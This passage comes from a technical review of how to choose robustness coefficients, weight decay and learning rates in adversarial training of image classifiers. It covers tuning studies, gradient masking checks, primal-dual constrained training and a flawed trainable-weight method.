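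Teymourian and colleagues used the same settings on six datasets and report no catastrophic overfitting. On PathMNIST, a medical image dataset, SORA had 84.9% clean accuracy and 35.5% accuracy under AutoAttack. Two earlier single-step methods, run with the settings from their own papers, had 1.9% accuracy under AutoAttack. A search for better settings found none that worked on both PathMNIST and other datasets.

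The evidence for the second-order step is narrower than the overall results suggest. On CIFAR-10, the step stayed at its maximum after a few early batches, so the adjustment was hardly active. The adjustment mattered on PathMNIST, where removing it cut accuracy under ten-step PGD from 45.6% to 17.2%. However, the 45.6% is 10 points higher than the accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with a gap of 4 points in the regular TRADES runs on CIFAR-100. The difference may be due to the dataset, but separate results for Square Attack would help rule out some gradient masking.

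### Too little weight or too much?

False robustness in TRADES comes from giving the robustness term too little weight, and a GradAlign coefficient that is too small leaves single-step training open to catastrophic overfitting. Too much weight causes the failures described in earlier sections, such as lost confidence, underfitting and constant outputs. Logit squeezing is an exception because adding the penalty produces the misleading score. Plain FGSM training has no robustness weight, and its catastrophic overfitting comes from an attack that is too weak for its radius.

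Too much weight is easier to notice than too little. It can produce a constant classifier, whose accuracy is equally low with or without an attack, so even a weak attack measures its robust accuracy correctly. Too little weight can raise both clean accuracy and PGD accuracy, so a search over β that relies on those two numbers can select a model with almost no robustness.

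## How should the coefficients be chosen?

The most reliable way to choose the coefficients is to search over them together, on the given network and dataset, and keep the most robust model that still has acceptable clean accuracy. The search also needs a gradient-free attack to catch gradient masking. Two tuning studies show what a search can gain and how to reduce the compute it needs, although neither varied weight decay or the β of TRADES. Other methods adjust β during training, but the user then has to choose a target instead.

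### Searching within an accuracy budget

In *Exploring the Hyperparameter Landscape of Adversarial Robustness*, Duesterwald, Murthi and colleagues (2019) varied the training radius in PGD adversarial training and the share of each batch that they replaced with attacked images. A share of *r* corresponds to a robustness weight of β = *r*/(1 − *r*), so a share of 0.9 gives β = 9. They trained 50 combinations ten times each, using a small convolutional network on MNIST and a 32-layer ResNet on SVHN. They measured accuracy under PGD at a fixed test radius of 0.3 for MNIST and 0.03 for SVHN.

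Robustness tended to rise as both settings increased, then fell sharply when both were high. Duesterwald and colleagues attribute the drop to networks too small for such strong attacks. The best range of settings differed between the datasets, and the SVHN results had several separate peaks. Some of the smaller bumps in the plots may come from interpolation between the settings used in training.

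They also compared grid search, random search, and a tree-structured Parzen estimator, which uses the results so far to decide what to try next. The estimator usually did best, except when there were very few trials, and all three came close to their best result after about 50 trials. They rejected any setting whose clean accuracy fell too far below that of ordinary training. The table shows what grid search found in 50 trials.

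| Dataset | Allowed loss of clean accuracy | Adversarial share | Training radius | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | No limit | 0.86 | 0.49 | 97.4% | 93.4% |
| MNIST | 1.6 points | 0.49 | 0.22 | 98.0% | 92.7% |
| SVHN | No limit | 0.48 | 0.049 | 70.9% | 40.0% |
| SVHN | 14 points | 0.22 | 0.032 | 85.6% | 38.3% |

On SVHN, the limit raised clean accuracy by 14.7 points and lowered robust accuracy by only 1.7 points. A search for robustness alone would not have found this tradeoff. The MNIST model slightly exceeds its budget, since ordinary training reached 99.8%. This can happen when the search checks the budget on validation images but the table reports test accuracy.

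Without a limit, the best training radius was about 1.6 times the test radius on both datasets. So although the threat model fixes the test radius, the training radius can be tuned. All the robustness figures come from PGD, so gradient masking could have affected which settings looked best.

### Predicting expensive results from cheap ones

In *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Adversarially Robust Models*, Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2023) tested 19,208 configurations over about 50,000 GPU hours. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet, ResNet-18 on SVHN and a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Most runs began with ordinary training and switched to adversarial training partway through. The nine settings they varied were the learning rate, momentum and batch size in each phase, the PGD step size, the share of training spent on the adversarial phase, and the share of attacked images in each batch.

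Tuning the ordinary and adversarial phases of training separately raises the number of combinations from 320 to 2,560. The best separate settings reduced clean error by 9% on average and error under attack by 5%, compared with the best shared settings. These reductions are relative, so a 5% reduction lowers a 50% error by 2.5 percentage points. Mendes and colleagues also report reductions of up to 80% in clean error and 43% in error under attack, but those comparisons include poor choices for the ordinary phase. Where separate tuning helped most, the better models were trained with lower learning rates and smaller batches in the adversarial phase.

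Training with fewer attack steps often ranks settings in nearly the same order as training with more steps, which is useful when the compute budget is limited. Mendes and colleagues compared the errors from twenty-step PGD training with those from training with shorter attacks. On ImageNet, every correlation was above 0.95, even for single-step training. On the other two datasets, the correlations were always above 0.8 for five-step and ten-step training but fell as low as 0.53 for single-step training, with the lowest values mainly for error under attack at larger radii. Catastrophic overfitting is a likely reason, since it can ruin a single-step run whose settings would work well with PGD. Five-step training is therefore a safer choice for a first screening, and on ImageNet it reduced the median training time by 42%, compared with 54% for single-step training.

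They then let a search program vary both the number of PGD steps and the number of epochs, so that it could test most settings with little compute. This program took less time to match the final result of a version that could not vary the PGD steps. It was 2.1 times as fast on SVHN and 1.28 times as fast on ImageNet, and on CIFAR-10 it needed 22 hours instead of 32.

The study tested only two values each of learning rate, momentum and batch size, and no run lasted more than 16 epochs. Robust overfitting often appears much later, so the weight decay that works best in a short run could be too small for a long one. The correlations also don't show whether low-compute training would rank values of β correctly.

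### A tuning procedure

These studies and the sweeps in earlier sections suggest the following procedure:

1. Take the norm and test radius ε from the threat model, and keep them fixed.
2. Search β, weight decay λ and the learning rate η together, on grids where each value is two or three times the previous one. For TRADES on CIFAR-10, a first grid could use β = 1.5, 3, 6, 12 and 24, λ from 10⁻⁴ to 2 × 10⁻³, and η = 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1.
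3. If the best value is at the edge of its grid, add values beyond it and continue.
4. Retrain the best few settings with at least three random seeds.
5. Compare the models on validation images, using PGD and Square Attack, and count an image as robust only if both attacks fail. Run AutoAttack on the finalists.
6. Test the chosen model once on the test set, and publish the clean and robust accuracy of every setting in the search.

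The coefficients need a joint search because they interact. Weight decay may act partly through the product ηλ, and the learning rate affects whether TRADES becomes unstable at a given β. With five values of λ, the grid above has 75 combinations. Random sampling takes fewer training runs. If 5% of the search range is good enough, 50 random draws have a 92% chance of including at least one good setting, however many coefficients the search covers. Penalties like ForwAbs, whose size grows rapidly with depth, need grids spaced by powers of ten.

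Three seeds can still miss a rare failure. If one run in ten suffers from the seed-dependent masking seen in TRADES, three runs have only a 27% chance of including it. AutoAttack therefore has to run on the exact model that someone will use. Small differences in robust accuracy may also be noise. With 1,000 validation images, a robust accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 1.6 points, though the difference between two models tested on the same images is usually more precise.

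Comparing methods fairly requires equal effort in tuning each one's coefficient. *TASER* (2026), which adds a smoothness term to existing training methods, keeps β at 6 for TRADES and uses a coefficient of 5 for MART, a related method. *Robust Alignment* (2026) instead varies the coefficient of every method it compares that has a regularization term, and reports that some methods are more sensitive than others to values that are too large.

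### An example with a minimum clean accuracy

Suppose an application needs at least 80% clean accuracy. All the numbers in this example are invented. The table shows validation results at the best learning rate, averaged over three seeds.

| β | λ | Clean | PGD | PGD and Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 86.0% | 53.0% | 38.0% |
| 3 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 83.5% | 50.5% | 47.5% |
| 6 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 81.5% | 52.0% | 49.5% |
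| 6 | 1 × 10⁻³ | 80.8% | 52.6% | 50.1% |
| 12 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 79.2% | 53.1% | 50.6% |

Among the settings with at least 80% clean accuracy, choosing by PGD alone would give β = 1, the least robust model in the table. With both attacks, the best choice is β = 6 and λ = 10⁻³. That λ is the largest in the grid, so λ = 2 × 10⁻³ is also tested. It gives 49.0% robust accuracy, but its clean accuracy of 79.4% is below the requirement, so the choice remains λ = 10⁻³. All three seeds of that setting meet the requirement, with clean accuracies of 80.3%, 80.9% and 81.2%.

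A reader who needs only 79% clean accuracy would choose β = 12, and one who needs 83% would choose β = 3. Publishing the whole table lets both readers choose β from the results of the same search.

### Raising β until the model meets a target

Constrained training starts from a requirement on the loss and lets the training program find the coefficient. Chamon, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses*, minimize the clean loss subject to a ceiling *c* on the loss under attack:

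$$\min_\theta\ L_{\text{clean}}(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad L_{\text{rob}}(\theta)\le c$$

A primal-dual method alternates between two updates, one for the weights θ and one for β:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\nabla_\theta\big(L_{\text{clean}}+\beta L_{\text{rob}}\big),\qquad \beta\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \beta+\eta_\beta(L_{\text{rob}}-c)\big)$$

The first update is an ordinary training step with the current β. The second raises β when the robust loss is above the ceiling and lowers it when the loss is below. If the ceiling is 1.25, the robust loss is 1.30 and the multiplier step $\eta_\beta$ is 0.1, β rises by 0.005. *Position* (2025), which argues for constraints in place of fixed penalties, presents this as learning the trade-off during training instead of choosing it by hand.

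If β settles at a positive value, that value is the rate at which the clean loss rises as the ceiling is lowered. At β = 6, lowering the ceiling by 0.01 would raise the clean loss by about 0.06. But β may not settle, because the best solution can jump as a coefficient rises, as in the deep linear networks discussed earlier. If the target falls between the levels before and after a jump, β can oscillate around the value where the jump occurs. Chamon and colleagues prove a guarantee for meeting the target, but it applies to a model drawn at random from those produced during training, so the last model still needs checking.

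The ceiling's effect also depends on which loss it limits. A network can meet any positive ceiling on the TRADES term by shrinking its logits, without changing any predictions. A ceiling on the cross-entropy of attacked images avoids this problem if the ceiling is well below the loss of a constant classifier.

The rule can also adjust β based on misleading measurements. If masking makes the attack fail, the measured robust loss falls and the rule lowers β, but in TRADES a small β makes masking more likely. Robust overfitting causes a similar error because the rule uses the loss on training images. Measuring the robust loss on validation images with a stronger attack would reduce both risks.

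### What happens when the target is out of reach?

If no model can meet the ceiling, β grows without limit. Suppose the robust loss can't fall below 1.30 and the ceiling is 1.25. With a multiplier step of 0.1, the gap of 0.05 adds 0.005 to β at every update, or 50 over 10,000 updates. The clean loss then has little effect on training, and the gradient of the total loss becomes so large that training may diverge. In the earlier curvature example, a learning rate of 0.1 became unstable at β = 5, which this rule would reach after 1,000 updates. If the program updated β only once per epoch, 200 epochs would add only 1 to β, and the problem might go unnoticed.

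Chamon and colleagues show that if some model beats the ceiling by a margin ξ, the best β is at most *B*/ξ, where *B* is the largest value the loss can take. Their proof also gives a tighter limit, which replaces *B* with the difference between that model's clean loss and the lowest possible clean loss. If the difference is 0.6 and the margin is 0.1, the best β is at most 6. With a margin of 0.01, the limit rises to 60, so a ceiling that is barely reachable can still require a very large β.

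One way to check a target is to train on the adversarial loss alone and see how low it gets. If it ends at 1.28, a ceiling of 1.25 is probably too strict for that network. Capping β also helps, and if β stays at the cap, that is a sign the target needs loosening.

### How strong is the evidence for primal-dual training?

*Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2021) reverses the roles of the two losses. Its method, DALE, minimizes the loss under attack while keeping the clean loss at or below ρ. The multiplier ν on this constraint weights the clean loss, so 1/ν corresponds to β. DALE also adds random noise to each step of its attack.

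In their plotted run, the clean loss started above the ceiling, so ν rose. After several epochs the clean loss fell below the ceiling, so ν declined and training concentrated on robustness. They also ran DALE with fixed values of ν. The table compares some of the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, under twenty-step PGD.

| Training | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| DALE, ceiling ρ = 0.5 | 86.0% | 48.4% |
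| DALE, ceiling ρ = 0.8 | 85.0% | 50.1% |
| DALE, ceiling ρ = 1.0 | 82.1% | 51.7% |
| DALE, fixed ν = 0.1 | 86.4% | 49.5% |
| DALE, fixed ν = 0.5 | 86.5% | 46.8% |
| DALE, fixed ν = 1.0 | 84.5% | 45.8% |
| PGD adversarial training | 83.8% | 48.1% |
| TRADES | 80.7% | 49.6% |

The table doesn't establish Robey and colleagues' conclusion, repeated in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), that DALE's robustness relies on adapting ν. A fixed ν of 0.1 beats the adaptive run with ρ = 0.5 on both measures. The other adaptive runs are more robust but have lower clean accuracy, so they may just be at different points on the same trade-off. The best fixed value was also the smallest tested, so a smaller ν might have matched the adaptive runs. Robey and colleagues tested robustness only with FGSM and PGD, so the comparison also needs repeating with AutoAttack.

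Newer evidence comes from reinforcement learning, where a program learns to control a simulated robot from rewards. In *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (September 2026) limited how much reward the controller could lose when an attacker altered its observations. They tested each method against 2,328 attackers in three environments. Compared with a fixed weight on the same kind of penalty, their constrained method raised the lowest average reward across three attack types from 3,796 to 4,802 in one environment and from 401 to 3,866 in another, but lowered it slightly in the third, from 1,129 to 1,074. The gains may not come from the changing weight alone, because the constrained method also balances the sizes of the two gradients.

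The tolerance itself needed tuning. In one environment, a variant of the method scored 888 when the allowed loss was 10%, 4,680 at 20% and 3,769 at 50%, so the strictest target made the controller much less robust. Andam and colleagues still used a grid search to choose their settings.

### Why a coefficient can't learn from the loss it multiplies

Some methods treat the coefficient as one more trainable weight and adjust it to reduce the same total loss. This fails when nothing else in the loss depends on the coefficient. For a total loss of $L_{\text{clean}}+wP$, where *P* is a penalty that is never negative, the derivative with respect to *w* is *P*. Gradient descent therefore gives

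$$w\leftarrow w-\eta P$$

and *w* can only fall. With *P* = 0.2 and a learning rate of 0.1, a coefficient of 1 reaches zero after 50 steps. If nothing stops it there, it becomes negative, and training then rewards the behavior that the penalty was meant to discourage. The primal-dual rule avoids this because it moves β in the direction that increases the loss and compares the penalty with a target.

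Writing *w* as an exponential keeps it positive, but it still shrinks toward zero. Forcing several coefficients to add up to 1 prevents them from all vanishing, but gradient descent then shifts weight toward the smallest penalty, which usually needs it least.

The method in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection* (Nasir, Javed and colleagues, May 2026) has this problem. It trains a network with two hidden layers to recognize malicious internet traffic. For each layer, it measures how much an attack changes the layer's output relative to the output's size, multiplies this score by a trainable weight, and adds the result to the loss with an overall coefficient of 0.3. The paper defines the weights as positive and starts them at 1, but its training algorithm doesn't keep them positive. After 20 epochs, they were −19.286 and −19.122.

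A negative weight rewards a layer for being more sensitive, although Nasir and colleagues interpret the more negative weight as stronger pressure on the more vulnerable layer. With final scores of 0.125 and 0.114, the term subtracts about 1.38 from the loss, and making either layer more sensitive would lower the loss further.

The final values mostly depend on how long training lasts. Nasir and colleagues use Adam, an optimizer that rescales gradients, so a weight pushed steadily in one direction moves by about the learning rate at each step. With a learning rate of 0.001 and about 1,029 steps per epoch, each weight should reach zero near the end of the first epoch and about −19.6 after 20 epochs, which is close to the reported values.

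The network still reached 33.2% accuracy under PGD, compared with 28.7% for the baseline, and both layers became less sensitive during training. This could be due to other parts of the loss, such as the classification loss on attacked inputs or the separate penalty on changes in the last hidden layer. Repeating the experiment with both weights fixed at 1, and again at 0, would show whether the layer penalty helps.

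### What each approach costs

A fixed coefficient adds nothing to the cost of a run, but every value in the search needs its own run. With ten-step PGD, a run takes about eleven times as much computation as ordinary training, so the grid of 75 combinations costs as much as 825 ordinary runs. The other approaches change either the cost of a run or the number that needs a search:

| Approach | Extra time per run | What still needs choosing |
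|---|---|---|
| Fixed β | None | β |
| Scheduled β or ε | Almost none | Final value and length of the schedule |
| Adaptive Weight Decay | Almost none | Ratio of the two gradients |
| Width Adjusted Regularization | Little | β for a small network |
| Primal-dual training | Up to one more pass per step | Target and multiplier step |
| Constrained method of Andam and colleagues | 14% to 19% | Tolerance and other settings |
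| Trainable weights of Nasir and colleagues | 18% | Overall coefficient and three others |

Primal-dual training adds little computation because updating β takes one subtraction, one multiplication and one addition. TRADES already computes both losses. PGD adversarial training would need one more pass for the clean images, which is about 9% more computation when the attack has ten steps. Andam and colleagues' method takes extra time because it balances the gradients.

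An adaptive rule saves computation only if tuning its target takes fewer trials than tuning β. At 15% more time per run, trying five targets takes about as long as trying six fixed values of β. The saving is larger when the same target works for several networks, as it did for Width Adjusted Regularization on three networks of the same design.
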